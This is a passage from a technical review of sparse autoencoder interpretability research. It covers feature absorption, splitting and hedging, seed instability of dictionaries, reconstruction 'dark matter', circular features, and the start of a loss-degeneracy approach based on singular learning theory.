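If the parent is active on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, separate latents have an average L1 norm of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With absorption, the average is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. The number of active latents on child inputs also falls from two to one, so a TopK autoencoder can activate another latent instead. Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty.

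Training can reach this solution gradually. If the child's atom takes in a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the parent latent can fall to 1 − δ on child inputs, and the L1 norm becomes

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1. It falls the whole way, so no barrier separates the correct solution from the absorbed one. The encoder achieves this by subtracting δ times the child's reading from the parent's. The parent's atom doesn't change, so inspecting that atom alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

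The calculation also helps explain the low cosine for "short". If the child is eight times as strong as the parent, merging them lowers the L1 norm from 9 to 8.06, which removes almost all of the parent latent's contribution. The merged atom absorbs the parent feature but has a cosine of only 0.12 with its direction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child and still recovered the other two. The features were perpendicular and there were fewer latents than dimensions, so absorption requires neither superposition nor an overcomplete dictionary. A basis chosen with the same sparsity penalty would have the same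 problem, but PCA would not because it has no such penalty.

Absorption can also occur when the nesting is imperfect. When the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, the parent latent fell to 0.67 instead of zero on inputs with both features. Tang and colleagues also prove that nested features create points where training can get stuck with absorbed latents, even without an L1 penalty.

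Splitting follows from the same calculation. If every base64 token belongs to one of the three narrower categories, the parent never occurs alone. Once each child's atom includes the parent's direction, the parent latent has nothing left to represent. Absorption occurs when some base64 tokens belong to none of the three categories. Dorrell describes it as splitting with one additional category, "none of the others".

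### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell generalizes this reasoning to any dictionary that minimizes the L1 objective, and assumes that the encoder always finds the best code. A better encoder would therefore not remove the predicted effects.

As a result, no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is active, unless their atoms point in the same direction. If a child latent were active only when a parent latent was, and their atoms pointed in different directions, one could lower the parent's activation slightly on the child's inputs and tilt the child's atom slightly toward the parent's. This would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. It doesn't work if the child is sometimes active without the parent, because the tilted atom would then add some of the parent's direction to those reconstructions, and the parent's activation can't go below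 zero to cancel it.

The full condition covers all the latents together. For a chosen latent, each input on which it is off gives a list of the other latents' values, with each value divided by its own latent's average over all inputs. Some weighted average of these lists must equal, for each other latent, one minus the cosine between its atom and the chosen latent's atom. This is a convex-hull condition, because the convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages.

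In the parent and child example, the child latent is always zero when the parent latent is off, so every weighted average is zero. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, but the atoms are perpendicular, so this solution fails. After absorption, the cosine is 0.71, so the required average is 0.29. The child latent is now active on 5 percent of inputs, always while the parent latent is off, and its value there is 20 times its average. Combining these inputs with ones where both latents are off can give any average from 0 to 20, so the absorbed solution meets the condition.

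Sparse independent features pass easily because when one is off, the others can still take their usual values. Mutually exclusive categories can also pass, which is why dividing a hierarchy into separate categories makes it stable.

### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting

Merging can lower the penalty even when features aren't nested. Whenever two latents with different atoms are active on the same input, replacing them with a single atom that points along their combined contribution lowers the L1 norm. Bussmann and colleagues describe dictionaries that represent "red triangle" with one latent instead of combining "red" and "triangle", a problem called feature composition. The number of atoms limits how much merging is possible. A dictionary needs 20 atoms to represent ten colors and ten shapes separately, but 100 to represent every combination.

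Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, giving every activation vector its own atom is an optimal solution. Vectors that lie in the same direction from the offset can share an atom, and those within a distance λ of the offset need none. Adding atoms stops helping once every reconstruction error has length at most λ. In a test on points arranged in a cross, only four of the 30 atoms were ever active, one for each arm. A language model's activations point in far more directions, so splitting is likely to continue at any practical dictionary size.

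A limited dictionary may also split common properties before it represents rare ones at all. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected loss is

Σᵢ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* occurs and *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) is its loss when it has *nᵢ* latents. Suppose one feature occurs on 10 percent of tokens and another latent would reduce its loss by 0.01. That latent lowers the total by 0.001. A first latent for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens lowers the total by only 0.00001, even if it reduces that feature's loss by 1.

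The objective also produces pairs of very frequently active latents with opposite atoms. Sun and colleagues (2025) found such latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2, active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs. The pairs disappeared when latents could take negative values. Dorrell solved the problem exactly for data that vary along a single line. An optimal dictionary then needs at most two atoms, which point in opposite directions.

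When λ is small, the best offset is the property's median, because it minimizes the total distance the latents have to cover. If a property takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, an offset of 2 with two opposite latents gives a total L1 norm of 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6, while an offset of 0 with one latent gives 10. A dense pair can therefore represent a single property, with neither latent active more than half the time. If the property is zero on more than half of the inputs, the median is zero and one latent is enough.

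### Checks on a trained dictionary

Dorrell tested the convex-hull condition on a dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which the dictionary had been trained. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none on English Wikipedia.

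This test is lenient for any one pair, since a single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough to pass. Dorrell also tested groups of up to 100 latents, but only for selected latents. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

The same dictionary did fail on other data. Dorrell applied it unchanged to the activations of other layers, using the same text:

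| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Pairs that broke the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average vector, so the count there is not very informative. Below the training layer, violations increased with distance from it.

Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it was active so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" was never active without it. On English text, that second latent was nearly always active without the first, so the apparent hierarchy was absent from the training data. A latent's description may not hold on unfamiliar data, and this check can reveal that risk with little effort.

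### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less room for splitting and absorption, but it has a different problem called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has no latent for a feature, latents for correlated features take in part of that feature's direction.

One of their examples has a single latent for a parent and a child. The parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with the child on 10 percent. If the atom points along the parent, the reconstruction always misses the child's direction, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the atom to about 0.96*p* + 0.29*c* reduces the error to 0.07. This is the first direction PCA would choose without subtracting the mean, so with only one latent, the dictionary mixes correlated features as PCA does.

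The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging when the child feature never occurs without the parent, because tilting the atom toward the child doesn't make the latent active more often. When two features were positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough penalty did remove the hedging. Features that tend not to occur together also cause hedging, but the latent then includes a negative amount of the missing feature. Two latents were enough to recover both features whenever they were correlated but not nested.

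Reconstruction error causes hedging, which gets worse in narrow dictionaries, while the pressure for sparsity causes absorption, which gets worse in wide ones. Dorrell reaches a related conclusion for a dictionary that has a "dog" latent but no "Labrador" latent. If the "dog" latent is active whenever the Labrador feature is present, an optimal dictionary must include some of the Labrador direction in the "dog" atom.

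Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing to train them, alongside copies without the additions. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, further training should remove those parts from them. They measured how much the old atoms changed along the new atoms' directions, compared with random directions. They found hedging at every size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was far more severe at 4,096 latents and below.

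Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because learned atoms tend to concentrate where activations vary most. Some of the measured change may reflect this concentration rather than hedging. In a more convincing example, a new latent responded to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages, and the old latent that changed most in its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

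### How well the remedies work

Changing the penalty can't solve both problems. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a single parent latent is cheaper than separate latents for *k* children that are active together. Each child's direction is the parent's plus a component of length α that is perpendicular to everything else. Separate latents reconstruct the vector exactly at a cost of λ*k*, where λ is now the penalty per active latent. One parent latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²*k*, so it is cheaper when

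λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but here the narrow latents disappear, rather than the broad latent losing cases. Trained TopK autoencoders switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. So a high penalty can remove detail without restoring separate latents for parent and child.

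Matryoshka training addresses absorption more directly by requiring smaller parts of the dictionary to rebuild the vector on their own. Suppose the smallest part contains only the parent latent. On a child input, this part's squared error is 1 if the latent is on and 2 if it is off. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the part's error but reduces the penalties for the small part and the whole dictionary by only about 0.3 in total at λ = 0.1.

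Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries trained on synthetic nested features kept the parent latents on and learned atoms that closely matched the true directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption than standard ones but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same latents.

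The smallest parts are also narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting their errors less, so that the positive child component from hedging cancels the negative one from absorption. In a synthetic test with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part gave an almost perfect result. When the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of parent inputs, no single weight worked for all three. With the best compromise, a weight of 0.17, the parent latent showed slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

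On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested parts and gave each part 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This weighting did better than both standard training and ordinary Matryoshka training on feature splitting, single-latent probing and one intervention measure. Higher weights scored better on a second intervention measure, which was meant to test much the same thing, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

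Another approach is to penalize overlap between atoms. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared products of all pairs of atoms to the loss of a TopK autoencoder. In the first parent and child example, the absorbed atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, so the pair adds 0.5 before weighting. In the "short" example, the cosine is 0.12, so the pair adds only about 0.015. A penalty strong enough to prevent that kind of absorption would also push apart atoms for features that really do have similar directions.

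*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalizes overlap between one latent's encoder row and another's atom, to reduce duplicate latents. This penalty would not detect absorption in the example, because the parent's encoder row, *p* − *c*, is already perpendicular to the child's atom, which points along *p* + *c*, and the child's encoder row is perpendicular to the parent's atom.

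### What splitting reveals about the network

A network can still have a broad feature when the latent for it splits. The probes found a direction for words starting with S, and the model used it even on words where the S latent was off. A narrow latent's atom may be the sum of several features, so the latent doesn't establish that the network has a separate feature for that exact combination. The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

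Splitting provides some evidence that the network's activations differ between the narrower cases. If digits and letters in base64 produced vectors in the same direction, dividing them between two latents would not reduce the loss. Testing whether the network uses the difference requires an intervention.

Absorption matters most when someone treats an inactive latent as evidence that a feature is absent. A latent for deception might miss certain kinds of deception because narrower latents represent them instead, and its strongest activating examples would not reveal the gap. *A is for Absorption* suggests looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its atom, which could identify latents worth checking. However, overlapping atoms can cause a mismatch even without absorption.

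## Unstable dictionaries and what they leave out

A latent with gaps may still correspond to something in the network, but a latent that disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder is harder to regard as one of the network's own units. Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so a simple test is to retrain with a different random seed and keep everything else the same.

### Matching latents across seeds

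Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

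Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents were trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different random seeds. Only 42 percent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

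Latents that recurred were easier to describe on average, but some that did not recur also had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity to the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A readable description therefore does not guarantee that a latent will recur, and a single training run can miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

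Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents recur across dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in 75 percent of them. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent. Training on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion only lowered the unstable share to about 8 percent.

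These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because this test ignores the encoder rows. The model, the location and the dictionary size also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the test.

### What the unstable latents contribute

The unstable latents contribute less to the model's performance. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and the model's loss still rose much less than when they removed the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

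Dictionaries may be unstable because several sets of atoms can describe the same region of activation space equally well, and the starting weights determine which set training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic vectors in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the first 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

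This pattern is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable atoms from different runs occupied similar subspaces, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable atoms. The unstable atoms therefore still spanned more than 450 effective dimensions, far more than the two of a shared plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may also cause instability.

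### Dictionaries of different sizes, and dictionaries of dictionaries

Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary might not contain the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). The paper tests completeness by moving latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones, a procedure called stitching.

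If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing some information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents whose atoms had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. By this threshold, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its atom.

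To test whether latents can be broken down into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 original atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

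The meta-dictionary explained only 55 percent of the variance in the atoms. A decomposition also doesn't prove that the network lacks a feature for Einstein, because absorption would produce the same result. The size of the meta-dictionary is as arbitrary as the size of the original. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

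Nelson and colleagues used their theorem about when two autoencoders agree to design the identifiable sparse autoencoder, which changes TopK in up to three ways. Latents can be negative, which removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms. A penalty pushes atoms that are likely to be active together toward right angles with each other. In one version, the encoder also refines its code over five steps.

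The table gives their results for Pythia-160M, with each row adding one change. The last column is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Design | Squared error | Cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
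| Several encoder steps added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On this model, allowing negative latents produced the whole gain, and the other two changes reversed part or all of it. The penalty did raise the overlap, from 0.40 to 0.47, when matching pursuit rather than the trained encoder computed the codes. It also gave the highest overlap on the image model DINOv2, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK. Probing accuracy for known concepts was almost the same for all four designs. Nelson and colleagues also report two intervention scores, but Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either.

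Another option is to keep only the atoms that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses a stricter selection, keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's next-token loss over seven rounds of training. Each round had about 65,000 latents, and the final core had 197. However, the researchers copied the selected latents' encoder rows into each new round and froze them, so the result shows that these latents stayed useful, which is weaker evidence than if each round had found them again from scratch.

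### The unexplained part of the activations

These comparisons all concern the part of the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) instead studies the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction, and tests how well a single fixed matrix can predict it from the activation.

For example, if none of a dictionary's atoms extends along the third axis, the error for the vector (*a*, *b*, *c*) is (0, 0, *c*), which a fixed matrix can compute exactly from the vector. A linearly predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions. If the error instead depends on which latents pass their thresholds, no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

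Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the matrix predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. Shrinkage explains only a little of this, since the predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation, and pure shrinkage would give a cosine of 1. In the middle layers, the linear part of the error got smaller as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given sparsity. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

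Engels and colleagues infer that the features a dictionary has yet to learn are mostly in the linear part of its error. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary, where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equally large. The autoencoders left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and the latents for the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences fit the inference but are modest.

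Both parts affect the model's output, since adding either one back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Gurnee had earlier found that reconstruction errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found that this gap disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations.

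Improving on the encoder by searching for a better code for each vector, with the same dictionary, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The linear part may be easier to reduce. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component to the autoencoder, which would act as a partial basis alongside the dictionary. This would suit the mixture of sparse and dense features that Bushnaq and colleagues considered possible.

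### Circles and other curves

Dictionaries also assume that each feature has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one. A multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because each can vary independently, while points on a circle form an irreducible one because each coordinate restricts the other.

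Researchers looked for irreducible features by grouping atoms with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

Covering a circle with many atoms lets a sparse dictionary approximate each point with fewer active latents. Four atoms along the positive and negative axes can rebuild any point exactly, but two latents are then active almost everywhere. If only one latent may be active at a time, 8 evenly spaced atoms leave an average squared error of 0.05 on a circle of radius 1, and 24 atoms leave 0.006. This division of a curve among many local latents is called tiling. A basis needs only two directions for the same circle, but rotating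 both by the same angle works equally well, so neither direction has a meaning of its own.

Tiling could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this by assuming that a feature's frequency falls with its rank *i* as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls with the number of latents representing it, *n*, as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of *N* latents represents grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would represent about 6.8 times as many features. In a simulation in which only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented 3 million features.

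It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the synthetic points varied in distance from the center as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped tiling, and extra latents soon brought no benefit. If real activations also vary in strength, curved features may do little harm to scaling.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports tests of five sparse autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B. All five needed many more atoms to reconstruct a curved feature than the number of dimensions it occupied. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Latents for the same curve were easier to group by when they were active than by how similar their atoms were, so the earlier search for circles may have missed some curves.

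The paper also offers tiling as an explanation for seed instability, because different tilings of a curve can be equally good. Tiling cannot be the whole explanation for circles. If two runs each place 24 atoms evenly around a circle but at different rotations, each atom in one run is still within 7.5 degrees of an atom in the other, a cosine of at least 0.99. The explanation works better for surfaces with more dimensions, or for atoms that also include parts of other features.

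Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous feature. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, changed activations in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on a late layer. Small changes had less effect near the seven weekdays than between them, as expected if the weekdays are separate states. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as times of day did. Steering around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, and weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters.

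In other experiments, the output had changed smoothly when researchers steered from one weekday to the next. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes when they steered close to the output, so the choice of layer may explain the difference. If the states are separate, seven latents describe weekdays reasonably well, although a list of latents leaves out the days' circular order. Researchers would need to run the same test on colors, years and temperatures.

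### Sparsity level and training text

The number of active latents also affects which dictionary training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on the same GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 latents each:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
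| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

Allowing more active latents made TopK dictionaries more accurate but less repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. The older L1 design was by far the most repeatable but had a larger error. Repeatable latents can still be wrong, because every run may make the same mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, the standard ReLU design recovered none of the true directions.

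There may be no single best sparsity level either. In synthetic tests with circles, spheres and other shapes, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that dictionaries described the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. With fewer, the dictionaries split each shape across unrelated groups of atoms, and with more, many redundant atoms were active at once. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, and it probably varies from token to token.

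A dictionary also depends on its training text, because its size is limited and it is more likely to include features that are common in that text. A feature that appears once in a thousand tokens of code but once in a million tokens of general text might get a latent in a dictionary trained on code but not in one trained on general text, even for the same network. Dorrell's test on unfamiliar text showed that the relations between latents can change as well.

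One proposed remedy is to train the dictionary on text the model generated. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who argued that outside text is partly out of distribution for the model. Cho and colleagues reportedly found that dictionaries trained on the model's own text agreed better across seeds.

### Structure in the data and structure in the computation

A more basic objection to using activations alone is that a layer's activations depend only on the input text and the weights before that layer. Replacing every later weight with a random number would completely change what the network does with its inputs, but it would not change the activations or any dictionary trained to reconstruct them. Such a dictionary can therefore describe regularities in the text that the rest of the network does not use.

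Braun and colleagues' 593 latents for a direction with almost no effect on the model are one example of this in practice. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that regularities in the data can produce circles and similar shapes. They also cite a study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts as circles but didn't use the circles to compute its answer.

The main reply is that training connects the two kinds of structure. Training a language model to predict text favors representations of the regularities that help with prediction. Leask and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board.

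A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports part of this reply. When they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated descriptions could still score well, as in the earlier tests on random networks. Repeatable latents therefore depend on what the network has learned, even if readable ones do not. The experiment does not show that later layers use any particular latent, since a trained network may also carry information it never uses.

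Showing that requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to the claim that it explains the network's computation, and they require interventions for claims near the top. Researchers can test latents this way after training, but by then the reconstruction loss has determined which directions they can test. Methods based on the Jacobian instead use the network's later computation to choose the directions.

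## Deriving a basis from degeneracy in the loss

A network's loss depends on its whole computation, including what happens after the layer under study. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) therefore derive a basis from how the loss changes around the trained weights. Apollo Research, the organization behind the work, gave two reasons for starting with the loss when it announced the paper. First, training lowers the loss, so the shape of the loss must determine which features a network learns. Second, trained networks do well on new data, and researchers have linked this to how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

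Degeneracy is the freedom to change a network's weights without changing what the network does. For example, an attention head contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output the same. Similarly, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves its contribution the same. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that the size of a single weight or gradient may therefore mean little by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a network to be easier to interpret once its description no longer contains such freedoms.

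### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models of this kind, measures degeneracy by volume. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) restricts the volume to the neighborhood of one trained solution, so λ describes only that solution.

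Suppose the loss is *w*² for a single weight *w*. It is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the network has a second weight that doesn't affect the loss, the low-loss region is a strip whose area also shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is still 1/2. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disk of area πε, so λ is 1. In each case, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

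For losses like these, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, also gives this number. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. The Hessian's rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

Some constraints affect λ but not the rank. For the loss *w*⁴, the curvature at zero is zero, so the rank is zero, but the loss is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For the loss *w*₁²*w*₂², changing either weight alone from zero leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it, so the low-loss region is shaped like a cross. The rank at the origin is again zero, while λ is 1/2.

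The theory also gives a reason to expect training to favor a low λ. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) restates Watanabe's result for a learner that starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. After *n* examples, the probability of a region of weight space is roughly proportional to e^(−*nL*)*n*^(−λ), where *L* is the region's lowest loss. If two solutions have the same loss but their values of λ differ by 1/2, the more degenerate one is about 1,000 times as likely after a million examples. Real networks learn by gradient descent and often stop before they reach a minimum, so it is uncertain how well this result applies to them.

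### The behavioral loss and the effective parameter count

The training loss is not ideal for counting the ways to implement one function, because different functions can have the same loss. A model that is right on the first of two inputs and wrong on the second has the same average loss as a model that does the reverse. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compare every setting of the weights θ with the trained weights θ*, using the behavioral loss, which is the average over training inputs of

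‖*f*_θ(*x*) − *f*_θ\*(*x*)‖²

where *f*_θ(*x*) is the network's output. This loss is zero at the trained weights, which are therefore always at a minimum, even if training stopped early. It is zero elsewhere only if the outputs are the same on every training input. This is a stricter requirement than equal training loss, so the learning coefficient is at least as high.

For a language model, a natural alternative to the squared difference is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses it to estimate the volume around a trained network from a small number of samples.

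The limit of small ε causes another problem, because it counts only exact freedoms. A trained network also contains some noise, and a researcher may want to treat two nearly identical functions as the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance ε and measure the exponent there:

λ(ε) = d log *V*(ε) / d log ε

In the loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴ with *c* = 0.1, both terms equal 0.0001 at *w* = 0.1. When the tolerance ε is far above 0.0001, the *w*⁴ term dominates and λ is about 1/4. When ε is far below 0.0001, the *c*²*w*² term dominates and λ is about 1/2. The effective parameter count is twice λ(ε) for the behavioral loss, so this weight counts as half a parameter at a coarse tolerance and as a whole one at a fine tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network free of all degeneracy would need exactly as many parameters as the network's effective count.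 They have no general rule for choosing ε, but suggest that the variation between networks trained from different seeds could set the scale.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use a smoother count. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ × μ/(μ + μ₀)

to their estimate of λ, where the experimenter's settings determine the threshold μ₀. With a threshold of 0.01, curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 add 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005.

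Ji and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of the loss reflects what parts of a network do. They used interventions to find the components of Pythia-1B that match closing brackets to opening ones, then tracked all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLPs across 154 training checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect on the task, though largely because both followed a trend shared across the model. This result gives the motivation some support, but it concerns whole components, and a basis requires directions within a layer.

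### Three sources of freedom

A layer's weights *W* turn its activations *f* into the next layer's preactivations, *p* = *Wf*, which are the values before the ReLU. The weight *W*ᵢⱼ connects activation *j* to neuron *i*. By the chain rule, its effect on output *k* of the network is

∂*y*ₖ/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = (∂*y*ₖ/∂*p*ᵢ) × *f*ⱼ

The first factor is a gradient backpropagated from the output, and the second is an activation. If either the gradients or the activations are linearly dependent, the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

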